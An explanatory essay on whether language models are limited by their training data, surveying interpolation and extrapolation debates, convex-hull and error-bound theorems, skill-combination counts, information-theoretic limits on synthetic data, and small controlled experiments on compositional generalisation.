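# Is AI Progress Limited by Training Data? The Evidence, and What It Means for Language-Based Applications

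## What it means to say that a model is limited to its training data

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that learns to produce text from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Many researchers therefore hold that a model can only extend or rearrange what its examples contain, and some of them conclude that artificial intelligence (AI) will improve in small steps. Others accept the limit but doubt that it matters much to people who work with language, since most of what those people write resembles something already written.

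The dispute is older than the current models. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, arguing that enough training data can produce a high score on any single task. In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues compared language models to "stochastic parrots", a phrase that became the sceptics' slogan. In Nautilus' summary, such models haphazardly stitch together samples from their training data. By contrast, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* commentary in early 2026 that today's models already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* collects some objections from philosophers.

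### How developers build a language model

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of these disagreements, describes two stages of training. The first is pretraining. The model, a network of simple units joined by numerical weights, receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), written P(token_i | token_1, …, token_i−1). After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. An algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this across a corpus that often contains trillions of words. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

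The second stage, post-training, makes the model useful. Developers train it further on sample prompts with good responses, and then on human rankings of its own responses. The most advanced models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts hard problems and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score may come from a person or from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an output is right, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests.

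This last step can take a model well beyond human text. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. In TWIML AI's *AI Trends 2026* (2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka counts reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards among the methods now central to progress in mathematics and coding. A current model's training data therefore includes a good deal that no person wrote.

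The training distribution is the range of examples a model was trained on and how often each kind appears. Researchers call a task out-of-distribution if it is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. Arithmetic in base ten is common on the web, but arithmetic in base nine appears in only a few textbooks and puzzles, so it may count as out-of-distribution even though the training data includes some examples of it. Coverage is how much of the space of possible tasks the training data samples.

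### Two opposite words for the same boundary

Interpolation means predicting between known examples, and extrapolation means predicting beyond them. People nonetheless use both "models only interpolate" and "models only extrapolate from their data" to mean that training data limits what a model can do.

One problem is that "between" training examples can mean different things. A strict geometrical definition of interpolation counts only points inside the convex hull of the examples, the smallest region without dents that encloses them all. Millière and Buckner instead define interpolation as prediction in regions that the training distribution supports well, under an appropriate notion of similarity, so what counts as interpolation depends heavily on that notion. A letter to a landlord in the form of a sea shanty is far from every example if one compares whole texts, but close to thousands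 if one compares metre, tone and subject separately.

Jeremy Howard describes the limit in terms of interpolation. He helped to invent the current method of training language models. His 2018 system, ULMFiT, learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia before a short second round of training fitted it to a particular task. He built it on the hunch that a network cannot predict words well without forming abstractions. To complete a sentence about something the US president vetoed in 1956, for example, it needs abstractions for presidents and leaders as well as a name. Although Howard therefore does not think models merely repeat their training text, he said flatly in *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* (2026), an interview with Tim Scarfe, that they cannot extrapolate outside the training distribution. He added that the distribution is so big, and the ways to interpolate within it so many,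 that nobody yet knows where the limits lie.

His reason comes from curve fitting. A smooth curve fitted through a set of points tends to veer off wildly past the last of them, and he thinks a language model does the same in many more dimensions. He also softened "can't" to "won't do it well", which is probably the claim to judge him on.

Howard's best evidence is a C compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that Anthropic's Claude wrote in Rust. Howard says its makers called this a clean-room job because Claude had no access to existing compiler code while it worked. He objects that the training data contained such code many times over, much of it built on LLVM, the widely used toolkit that Chris Lattner created. He says Claude's compiler reproduces a design choice that Lattner now regards as a mistake and that nobody else made. Scarfe points out that Claude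 also had a suite of tests to run after each change, so feedback guided its work. Howard thinks the tests aren't needed to explain the result. The shared design choice is hard to explain unless Claude borrowed it, but it doesn't show how much of the rest Claude borrowed.

He also reports that several times a day, when he is working at the edge of his own research, a model goes from incredibly clever to "worse than stupid". He takes this as a sign that he has left the training distribution. This is weaker evidence because the reasoning is circular, since he uses the failures to decide where the distribution ends and then says the model failed because it was outside the distribution. To test the claim, someone would have to identify which tasks lie outside the distribution before trying the model on them.

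Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, use the word "extrapolation" instead. Their middle view, "context-directed extrapolation", is that a model extrapolates from priors, the tendencies it picked up in training, and that the prompt selects which priors apply. They gave a base model, Llama 3 70B, the line "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", and it continued with 12. The two examples had steered it to a modified addition, a + b + 1. A plain request can steer a model that has learned to follow instructions, without any examples.

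Bonial and colleagues think this explains the failures as well as the successes. They cite experiments in which models scored lower, though still above chance, when researchers moved familiar tasks to unfamiliar settings such as base-nine arithmetic. Pretraining data affects even a very abstract skill. A model that has seen a random token A followed by B will tend to produce B when A appears again, but less reliably if the tokens were rare in pretraining. Bonial and colleagues place models at "Understand", below "Apply", on a scale from educational psychology. A pupil who can explain what a verb is and pick out familiar ones is at "Understand", while a linguist who can work out the parts of speech of a language new to her is at "Apply".

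Bonial and colleagues make specific predictions, which most people in this dispute do not. They say that rewording a prompt without changing the task should shift a model's results, and that scores should vary widely on Apply-level tests where the priors are weak. They grant that their account would be incomplete if a model kept up its Apply-level performance under changes of context that rule out help from training priors. Ruling out that help is very hard when outsiders cannot search the training corpus. Some of their evidence is also dated. On a test of spotting social blunders, the best models scored 0.4 and children aged nine to eleven scored 0.82, but the test dates from 2023 and the models were versions of Flan-T5, which are small by later standards. They also limit their thesis to text-only models without tools or feedback, so it does not cover a system that runs its own code and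 reads the error messages.

### Five claims behind one phrase

"Limited to its training data" can mean at least five things, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others. None of the five follows from the fact that pretraining rewards next-token prediction. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy. It ignores the later stages of training and treats the objective a system was trained on as a complete description of what the system does.

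The crudest claim is that models only copy their training data. In 1981, Ned Block imagined such a machine, a "Blockhead" that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a giant database of all possible exchanges. One apt output that appears nowhere in the training data would refute the claim. Millière and Buckner regard the matter as settled, because models memorise some passages word for word but also produce text that is not in their training data, and they can memorise only a limited amount. In an example from Bonial and colleagues, researchers invented the phrase "winking at pringles", defined it once as indulging in frivolity, and found that models could interpret new uses of it. Copying may still explain particular results, especially where there is contamination, which means that the training data include test questions or their answers.

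A more careful sceptic accepts all this but holds that models answer well only when a question is close to their training examples. Small changes to a familiar question can cause a model to make mistakes. Millière and Buckner mention that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems can still fail on variations of the old question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. To refute the sceptic's claim, an experimenter would choose a measure of distance from the training data in advance, then show that accuracy holds up as the distance grows. A decline in accuracy would not by itself distinguish models from people, who are also more likely to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion.

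Another claim is that models recombine known parts but add none. Recombination here means putting known skills, facts or methods together in a way the training data never showed. Scarfe brought up Margaret Boden's division of creativity into combinatorial, exploratory and transformational kinds. Howard grants that models can do a great deal of the first kind, and he thinks Boden might be shocked at how far it goes when the parts are all of recorded knowledge. A model would refute the claim by using a rule or method that was not in its data and does not break down into parts that were. But almost any idea, including a human one, breaks down into older parts if one looks hard enough, so the claim can't be refuted unless somebody lists the parts beforehand.

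Researchers can draw up such a list when they write the training data themselves. They might train a model on sentences where a word appears only as the subject and test it as an object, or train on phrases nested two deep and test deeper ones. Millière and Buckner report that standard models do almost perfectly with known words in familiar structures and fail almost completely with structures they have not seen. Later work attributed much of that failure to quirks in how the tests encoded their answers, and scores rose considerably once the quirks were removed. A failure on this sort of test is therefore worth rechecking before anyone bases a theory on it.

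The claim that models cannot surpass the people who wrote their data is about level of skill, and Silver and Sutton defend a version of it. They argue that imitating people gives a model competence across many tasks but probably not superhuman ability in the important ones. Human ratings also limit a model, because it cannot learn a better strategy from a rater who fails to see that it is better. A model would refute the claim by scoring higher, on a task with an objective measure, than the best people whose work went into its data. The comparison has to be with the best people, because a model that knows some tax law and some Finnish already outdoes most tax lawyers at Finnish, which does not refute the claim. Silver and Sutton apply the limit only to imitation. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play both games.

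The strongest of the five claims is that models cannot form new concepts. It differs from the claim about level, since a program can beat every grandmaster using concepts that grandmasters already have. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. One could test the claim by training a model on text up to some date and checking whether it arrives at an idea that people introduced later, though judges would still disagree about how much of the idea was already in circulation. Even the *Nature* commentary does not claim that models have got this far. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, it ranks evidence of intelligence in three tiers and holds that frontier models meet the lower two, while revolutionary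 scientific breakthroughs belong to the top tier.

### From a finite stock of text to small steps

The pessimistic forecast rests on an argument that people seldom write out in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. A model's abilities cannot go beyond its training distribution.
2. So its abilities grow only when its training data grows or improves.
3. The stock of good human text is finite, and developers have used most of it.
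4. New text arrives slowly and mostly resembles the old.
5. So abilities will grow slowly from here.

Silver and Sutton support the third step. They wrote in April 2025 that developers had used, or would soon use, most of the data sources that could still improve a strong system, and that progress from human data alone was slowing. But they did not accept the conclusion, and inferred instead that models need another source of data, their own experience.

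The second step would follow from the first if models could only copy, but a model that recombines what it has learned can get better at combining the same parts. Suppose that a model can learn a thousand separate skills from the world's text and that a typical task calls for five of them. There are more than eight trillion ways to choose the five. A corpus of a few trillion words cannot hold a worked example of each, so a model that handles a tenth of these combinations has plenty of room to improve without any new text.

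Reinforcement learning challenges the second half of the argument, because attempts that pass a verifier become new training data. AlphaProof, for example, generated a thousand times more proofs than it started with. But synthetic data (data that a model or a program produces) does not automatically remove the limit, and Silver and Sutton expect an improving system to outgrow any fixed procedure for generating it. Many skills also have no verifier. For example, there is no equivalent of a proof checker for judging whether a letter is tactful. The argument for small steps is most plausible for skills like this, where written records are scarce and no procedure can grade the attempts.

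### Why small steps can still change a lot of work

The practical reply is that, even if models are limited to their training data, much useful work falls within that limit. Letters, summaries, translations, routine reports and standard pieces of code all have many precedents. The details of a case, such as the client's name or the disputed clause, are not in the training data, but a user can put them in the prompt, and the "winking at pringles" result shows that models can use details supplied this way. Howard makes the same point from the sceptical side. He says the difference between pretending to be intelligent and being intelligent is unimportant as long as one stays in the region where the pretence works, and that region includes a great many tasks.

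His experience is also a reason not to make too much of this. A language model types perhaps 90 per cent of his code, but he reports that he is not much more productive, because typing was never the slow part. A model can cover a task without changing the job much. A user who cannot see where the region ends must also keep checking the output, which takes time.

Still, the forecast of small steps and the forecast of large practical change can both be true, because the first is about how fast capability grows and the second is about how much work people hand over at a given level of capability. If all development stopped tomorrow, offices could still spend years finding uses for the models they already had. Conversely, a model that proves new theorems may not change the work of an insurance office.

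Small gains in accuracy can also make a large difference in use. If a job has twenty steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish without error about 36 per cent of the time, assuming its errors are independent. At 99 per cent per step, the figure is about 82 per cent. A test of single steps would show only a modest improvement, even though the model has gone from usually failing at the whole job to usually completing it.

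The practical reply still depends on models doing more than copying, however. An office has limited use for a model that can only retrieve old letters, because it also has to deal with new names, unfamiliar facts and the occasional strange request. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how accurate a model is on inputs that differ from its training examples.

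## What mathematics says about going beyond the examples

How accurate a model can be on inputs unlike its training examples is partly a mathematical question, and people on both sides of the dispute cite theorems. Most of the theorems are sound, but people often take them to prove more than they do. Each holds under specific conditions that a language model in practical use may not meet.

### Inside and outside the convex hull

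The geometric argument treats every example as a point. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for instance, is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in 784-dimensional space. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the strict convex-hull definition of interpolation, which counts every point outside the hull as extrapolation.

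In any number of dimensions, a point is outside the hull exactly when some weighted sum of its coordinates is higher than the same sum for every example. Suppose the examples are people and the only coordinate is height. A newcomer is outside the hull only if she is taller or shorter than everybody, which is rare in a large group. Now suppose we record a hundred measurements for each person, from shoe size to resting pulse. There are infinitely many ways to weight and add these measurements, and the newcomer is outside the hull if even one of them gives her the highest total, so she is more likely to be outside than when we measured only height.

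More examples make a new point less likely to fall outside the hull, but the number needed grows very fast with the number of dimensions. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues give a threshold of 2^(d/2)/d examples. With many more than that, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull, and with many fewer it almost surely falls outside. For d = 100, the threshold is 2^50/100, or about eleven trillion examples. For d = 512, it is about 2 × 10^74.

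The true number is probably much larger still. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) reports that the hull of random points fills a ball only when the number of points reaches roughly d^(d/2), which is 10^100 for d = 100. For a cube the figure is about 2.14^d, or 10^33. The formula in the 2021 paper seems instead to give the number of points one can draw before any of them is likely to land inside the hull of the rest, which happens long before the hull fills the ball. If so, the error doesn't weaken the paper's conclusion, since even fewer new points would fall inside the hull than it claims.

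Balestriero and colleagues also tested real pictures: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR) and larger ones (ImageNet). They ran each picture through an image-recognition network to get its embedding, the list of numbers by which the network represents it, which had 512 entries. They then picked some of the entries at random and checked how many test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures on those entries alone. With 10 entries, 90 to 95 per cent did. With 30, the share was 14 per cent for MNIST, 1 per cent for ImageNet and zero for CIFAR. Untrained networks and random projections gave similar results, with 81 to 94 per cent inside at 10 dimensions and 0 to 22 per cent at 30. A picture that lies outside the hull on 30 entries also lies outside it on all 512, so the share inside can be no higher for the full embeddings.

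They conclude that current models almost always extrapolate. Since many of those models are very accurate, being outside the hull doesn't mean that a model will handle an input badly. The conclusion also conflicts with the claim that models "only interpolate", if interpolating means staying inside the hull.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the facts about high dimensions but disputes the conclusion, arguing that the number of coordinates in a network overstates the number of ways its data vary. For example, two artificial neurons might both respond to the angle of a line, each most strongly at a different angle. If one plots the first neuron's response against the second's, the possible angles trace out a curve. An angle halfway between two training angles lies between them on the curve, but not on the straight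 segment that joins them. It is therefore outside the hull, even though it is an intermediate case.

To test whether real networks behave like this, Bonnasse-Gahot trained small classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and took the 128 activations of the last layer before the decision. An autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it, could compress those 128 numbers to 8 or even 4 without losing classification accuracy. In these compressed spaces, nearly all the test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures. In the raw activations they did not, so the reply depends on whether the compressed space fairly describes what the network represents.

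More important for the dispute, distance to the nearest training picture predicted correct classification much better than hull membership did. The two could be compared because, with 16 numbers in the middle layer, only about half of the test pictures fell inside the hull. A picture just outside the hull but close to a training example was likely to be classified correctly, while one inside the hull but far from every example was at greater risk of error. Hull membership had no reliable effect of its own. The pattern for distance did not hold for some distance measures in the weakest CIFAR-10 networks.

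The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Whether a point is inside the hull depends on the coordinates, and a network transforms its coordinates nonlinearly as it computes. Balestriero and colleagues had already tried artificial data that lay along a single curve, and still needed exponentially many examples because the curve wound through many dimensions. Saying that a model interpolates is therefore meaningful only for a given choice of coordinates, and by itself it predicts little about accuracy.

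Distance predicts failures better, which gives some support to the sceptic's view that models answer well only when a question is close to their training examples. The support is limited because the networks were small image classifiers. The distances also came from the networks' own representations, so a picture may have ended up far from the others because the network misread it. Predicting failures in advance would require a distance that doesn't depend on the model under test.

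### The Novelty Horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) have since applied the hull to language models in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They argue that a model cannot reliably perform a task if it requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data, requires causal reasoning that the statistical patterns in the text do not contain, or concerns something that first became known after the training data ends.

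Whether an output lies outside the hull depends on the space used, and the definition requires only "an appropriate vector space", with token embeddings and feature representations as examples. In an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, almost every new output lies outside the hull, so a model should fail at almost every new request, including routine letters. In a compressed space of four or eight dimensions, most new cases might lie inside, and the condition would exclude very little. Unless somebody fixes the space before seeing the results, "outside the hull" may end up meaning "the model got it wrong", the same circularity that weakens Howard's evidence from his own research. Kimuya and colleagues justify the condition by saying that a language model is a statistical interpolator with no capacity to extrapolate, which assumes what the argument was supposed to establish.

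The researchers also had a language model write scripts to generate readings from a short-circuit test in which diodes clamp the voltage, then compared the output with readings from a real circuit. The model was given only the basic circuit values in one version and the full experimental procedure in another. The generated voltages, currents and resistances fitted Ohm's law to within about 5 × 10^-17 ohms, whereas the real readings scattered by about 6 × 10^-3 ohms because real sensors make independent errors. Even with the full procedure, the model generated only readings below 0.3 volts, so it missed the region where the diodes take effect.

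These are serious faults, and data like this could mislead a careless researcher. But a script that calculates one quantity from the others will obey Ohm's law exactly, whether the task lies inside or outside a hull. Kimuya and colleagues also say that the circuit meets all three of their conditions, so we can't tell from the failure whether the hull had anything to do with it. A single circuit is also weak evidence for a limit on every language model.

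### A ceiling on error

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that the success of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, depends on how far the test questions depart from the training data. They compare whole distributions instead of locating single points.

They measure the departure by total variation distance. To find it, one looks for the set of questions on which the two distributions differ most in probability, and takes the difference. Suppose that tax questions make up 30 per cent of the training data and 40 per cent of the test, and that nothing else changes within either group. The distance is then 0.1. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap at all. The theorem is:

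test error ≤ training error + 2B × distance + B × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest error a single answer can have, n is the number of training examples, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, then B = 1. Suppose a model gets 2 per cent of a million training questions wrong and the distance is 0.1. For δ = 0.05 the last term is about 0.001, so the model should get at most about 22 per cent of the test questions wrong.

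The last term is right for a model chosen before the examples were drawn, but it needs a correction for a model fitted to them. A fitted model could have memorised the examples, and it would then have no training error but might still fail on new questions from the same source. The correction does not affect the rest of the argument.

The inequality puts a ceiling on the error, and the true error can be anywhere below it. In the tax example, the model may well still get only 2 per cent wrong, if tax questions are no harder for it than others. Once the distance reaches one half, the ceiling is at least 100 per cent and so rules nothing out. A tighter version, with B in place of 2B, becomes uninformative only when the distributions do not overlap. If the test questions have no overlap with the training data, neither version can show whether the model will succeed or fail.

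Addition is a counterexample to the pessimistic reading. Suppose a program learns the ordinary method of adding from sums of numbers below a thousand, and someone then tests it on larger numbers. The training and test distributions don't overlap, so the distance between them is 1, yet the program makes no mistakes. The distance is also close to 1 for much everyday work, such as answering an office worker's question about something that happened this week, because such prompts had almost no chance of appearing in a corpus from last year. This is true whether models do that work well or badly.

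Proving that a model will fail requires a lower bound on its error, and no such bound exists without further assumptions about the model and the task. Zhao and colleagues accompany the theorem with experiments on models they trained on artificial data, and the support for their claim about failure has to come from those experiments.

### What the learner assumes

Nothing so far rules out or guarantees success beyond the examples, because examples alone never determine how to continue. The numbers 2, 4, 8 might go on with 16, if each is double the one before, or with 14, if the nth number is n² − n + 2. A learner that answers 16 prefers doubling, and that preference can't have come from those three numbers. Researchers call such preferences inductive biases. They come from the model's design, the way it trains and, in a large language model, everything else it has learned.

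In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2021), Keyulu Xu and colleagues studied how one common kind of neural network behaves outside the range of its training examples. Each unit in the network, called a ReLU, outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The network can therefore only compute functions made of straight pieces joined at a finite number of bends, so far enough out in any direction, the function is straight. Xu and colleagues proved that in very wide networks, training makes the function straighten soon after the input leaves the range of the examples.

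Suppose such a network learns y = x² from examples between 0 and 10. Inside that range, it can match the curve as closely as one likes by using many short pieces. At x = 10 the curve has a slope of 20. If the network carries on at that slope, it predicts 100 + 10 × 20 = 300 at x = 20, but the right answer is 400. If the rule were y = 3x + 2 instead, the same network could extend it correctly, provided that the examples covered enough directions. These networks therefore go wrong less wildly past their last example than the fitted curve in Howard's picture, and for some rules they don't go wrong at all.

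Xu and colleagues then showed how a designer can build the right assumption into a system. A program can find the shortest route through a road network by repeatedly adding up distances and keeping the smallest total. Adding is linear, but taking the smallest is not. If the design already includes a step that takes the minimum, the system only has to learn the linear part, and it can then handle larger road networks than any in its examples. Today's language models are not plain stacks of ReLUs, so we can't infer their behaviour directly from this theorem. But success outside the examples still depends on whether the assumptions built into the system suit the task.

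In *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to text. They note that a deployed model is almost never given the exact context it saw in training. In both training and use, their model randomly alters the preceding text before predicting the next token, mainly by inserting synonyms of some words. They assume that an unfamiliar passage should behave like a familiar one with nearly the same meaning. They prove that the altered model can extrapolate perfectly if either the underlying model already can or the alterations are of a suitable kind, and they report better predictions outside the training text with little loss inside it.

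The guarantee depends on whether the "suitable kind" assumption fits the task. The assumption is harmless and useful for a paraphrased complaint letter, but it could do damage in a contract, where "shall" and "may" are close to each other but have different consequences.

### Counting combinations of skills

Language offers one assumption that seems to suit a great many tasks, which is that a new task is a new combination of familiar skills. Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal built a theory on it in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), and part of their case is a count. The earlier example of a thousand skills, taken five at a time, gives

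1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 / 120 ≈ 8.25 × 10^12 combinations.

A training corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains 3 × 10^10 passages of 500 tokens, roughly a page each. If each passage shows a different combination of five skills, the corpus covers one combination in 275. If a model trained on it then performs well on a random tenth of all the combinations, it has succeeded on about 8 × 10^11 of them. At most 4 per cent of those can have appeared in its training data, so copying could not account for the rest.

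The result depends heavily on the number of skills on a page. A page that draws on ten skills contains 252 different sets of five, and 3 × 10^10 such pages could in principle cover over 90 per cent of the combinations. But if pages draw on ten skills, tasks presumably do too, and there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten skills from a thousand, so the corpus again falls short, by a much wider margin.

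The count can't show that a model succeeds on the unseen combinations. To argue that it does, Arora and Goyal need two assumptions. They treat the skills in a passage as if they were drawn at random, so that every skill appears in many different mixtures and the model can't learn it in only one setting. They also assume that as a model gets better at predicting the next word, it improves proportionally at answering questions that test the skills in the passage. Prediction improves steadily as models grow, so under these assumptions competence on combinations must improve too.

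The assumption that skills mix randomly is doubtful, because skills cluster in real text. Legal reasoning usually appears with formal prose and seldom with rhyme, so a model might learn a version of legal reasoning that only works in formal prose. The theory also takes the list of skills as given, so it can explain how a model gets beyond the combinations in its data, but not whether a model could acquire a skill that its data never showed.

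### Whether a model can learn from its own output

The argument for small steps also depends on the premise that abilities grow only when the training data grows or improves. That premise would be false if a model could produce useful training data for itself. A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to rule this out.

It concerns mutual information, written I(X; Z), which is the amount by which knowing Z reduces one's uncertainty about X, in bits. Let X be whatever determines the right answers to a task, D the training data, and Z the trained model. If the model has no access to X except through D, then

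I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

To prove this, we can split the information that D and Z jointly carry about X in either order, which gives I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z). The term I(X; Z | D) is zero because the model adds nothing about X once we know D, and I(X; D | Z) can't be negative. Therefore I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D), which means the model can't carry more information about X than D does.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to a chain of models in which each new model learns only from synthetic data written by the previous one. At every step, the information about the task can only stay the same or fall. Sampling and training errors usually make it fall, which would explain the degradation known as model collapse. They saw something similar when training a model to judge replies. The model had to work out the criteria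 itself and learned from its own earlier verdicts. Although the replies stayed the same, it accepted fewer of them each round, until it rejected nearly all of them.

The inequality is consistent with synthetic data being useful, because a model can get better at a task without gaining information about it. For example, a model could answer each question fifty times, train on its own most frequent answer, and become more reliable. This would add no information about the world, but it would make information already in the weights easier to get out.

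Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take this objection much further. Their main example is AlphaZero, which learned from self-play without any human games. It started with the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are short to write down. By the standard measures of information, the trained network could contain hardly any more information than that short description. Yet the network is large and plays better than any person, so it clearly learned a great deal.

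They argue that the standard measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the rules of chess already contain every good move, and playing the games adds no information. A real learner can't work out the good moves from the rules in any reasonable time, so the results of a long computation give it new information. Cryptography also relies on real observers having limited computing power. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret key into a long string of digits that looks random to anyone who has realistic computing power and doesn't have the key.

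Finzi and colleagues therefore propose a measure called epiplexity, which accounts for the learner's limited computing power. Among the models that the learner can run within those limits, one finds the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. Epiplexity is the information in that model. The unpredictable remainder counts separately, as time-bounded entropy. A file of random passwords has plenty of entropy but hardly any epiplexity, because it contains nothing to learn. The source code of an algorithm has more epiplexity, because its parts depend on each other over long distances. One can roughly estimate epiplexity by plotting a network's prediction error as it trains and taking the area between the curve and its final level.

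On this measure, computation can create information that a limited learner can use. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few simple rules. As the game runs, moving shapes appear that the rules don't specify, and they interact in regular ways. An observer too slow to simulate every cell benefits from learning about these shapes. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model takes from its data, but, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, it does not guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task outside that data.

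Li and colleagues keep the standard measure and look instead at what enters the training loop. Suppose that an outside signal S affects which outputs the model learns from. S might be the verdict of a proof checker, the result of running some code, or a fixed set of marking criteria. The limit for the next model then becomes

I(X; next model) ≤ I(X; current model) + I(X; S | current model).

The last term is the information about the task that the signal provides and the current model does not already contain. Without a signal, this term is zero and the old limit returns. With a signal, random variation in the model's attempts supplies candidates and the signal selects among them. The signal also has to stay independent of the model. A fixed set of criteria would have helped keep the verdicts consistent in the case of the judge with drifting standards. Like the bound on test error, this is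 only an upper limit, so a useful signal makes improvement possible but does not ensure it. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so a million verdicts carry at most 125 kilobytes, about the length of a novella.

That seems very little to explain large gains in mathematics or programming, so both answers are needed here. Once the rules of chess are given, there is no uncertainty about which moves are best, so the mutual information is zero and, by Li and colleagues' formula, AlphaZero learns nothing from its wins and losses. Epiplexity can account for that learning. The same goes for a proof checker, which only draws out what the axioms already imply. In areas like these, a model may go a long way beyond its original examples by computing and checking. Where known rules do not determine the answer, computing cannot replace evidence. Self-play cannot reveal whether a new drug works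 or whether a particular client found a letter tactless, and a model can learn such things only if somebody runs the trial or asks the client.

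## Experiments on models whose training data is fully known

Theorems can establish that a model can solve problems outside its training examples, but not how often it does. Measuring that requires knowing what the examples were. The developers of most large models keep their training text private, so when such a model solves a problem that looks new, outsiders can't tell whether the text contained a near-copy. Its failures are just as hard to interpret, because the text may have contained many similar problems or none.

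Some researchers write the training data themselves and train a small model on nothing else, so they know exactly how a test differs from the training data. But these models are tiny by commercial standards and learn artificial tasks, so a result may not carry over to a model trained on a large part of the web.

### Picking a known rule instead of combining two

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, with 9.5 million parameters (adjustable weights). Each training example was a list of inputs and outputs from one function, which was a straight line half the time and a sine wave the other half, and the model had to predict the next output. It learned to do this well for lines and waves it had not seen before.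 From a few points, it could identify whether the function was a line or a wave, and roughly which line or wave it was.

The researchers then tested the model on weighted sums of a line and a wave. When one made up most of the sum, the predictions were reasonable, because the curve was nearly a plain line or wave. When both contributed substantially, the predictions were erratic and did not follow from the points in the prompt.

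This is only limited evidence against the idea that models recombine what they know, because no training example required a sum, and picking one family worked perfectly for every example the model saw. In another test, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained the same kind of model on linear formulas with 20 variables, in which either all the variables mattered or only two did. On in-between cases, such as formulas with four relevant variables, it did as well as models trained on only one of the two kinds, and its predictions fell between theirs. So even this small network could sometimes blend what it had learned, although it failed to blend a line with a wave.

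A fairer test would show the model some combinations and hold back others. Zhao and colleagues did this in DataAlchemy, an artificial setting they built to test their claim that chain-of-thought reasoning breaks down away from the training data. Its "texts" are short strings of letters. The operation F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and told to apply F1 and then F2, the model should write NCCY, then the answer, CCYN.

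Two operations can be applied in sequence in four ways, counting repeats. A model trained on three of these sequences got every problem of those three kinds right but only 0.01 per cent of the fourth. It got none right when the problems required an operation that had not appeared in training. The 0.01 per cent was luck, because both operations turn some strings, such as ANAN, into the same result, NANA in this case, so a model that applies the wrong one still gets the right answer. This happens for 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006 per cent, which is enough to account for the score.

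The models' wrong answers followed the sequences of operations they had seen in training. Zhao and colleagues asked one model, which had trained only on F1 followed by F2, to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC, then applied F2 instead of the second F1 and answered HFCU. The right answer was HUSP, because shifting a letter 13 places twice returns it to where it started. The same kind of model answered every F2-then-F1 problem correctly, but the steps it wrote down still followed the trained order and were wrong every time. Its answers were right only because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. When the researchers added a third operation, which reverses the string, the order did matter, and a model that had seen only one order of F2 and the reversal solved no problems in the other order.

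Models also had trouble with unfamiliar lengths. Those trained only on four-letter strings got no three-letter or five-letter problem right, and one answered a five-letter problem with four letters. Scores improved when the researchers packed the training text in a way that exposed the model to a range of lengths.

These results are strong evidence against the view that a network will automatically learn a general rule from correct examples. However, the training data contained a huge number of different strings but at most three combinations of operations, and a network can memorise three combinations more easily than it can learn to follow instructions in general. Natural text contains an enormous number of combinations, so a model has far less opportunity to get by with memorising each one.

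### Filling a gap with a few examples

Very little extra data was needed to fix the failures on new combinations. The model quickly learned to handle the missing kind of combination when examples of it made up about 0.015 per cent of the data in a further round of training. That is about 70 examples, if the percentage refers to all the four-letter strings.

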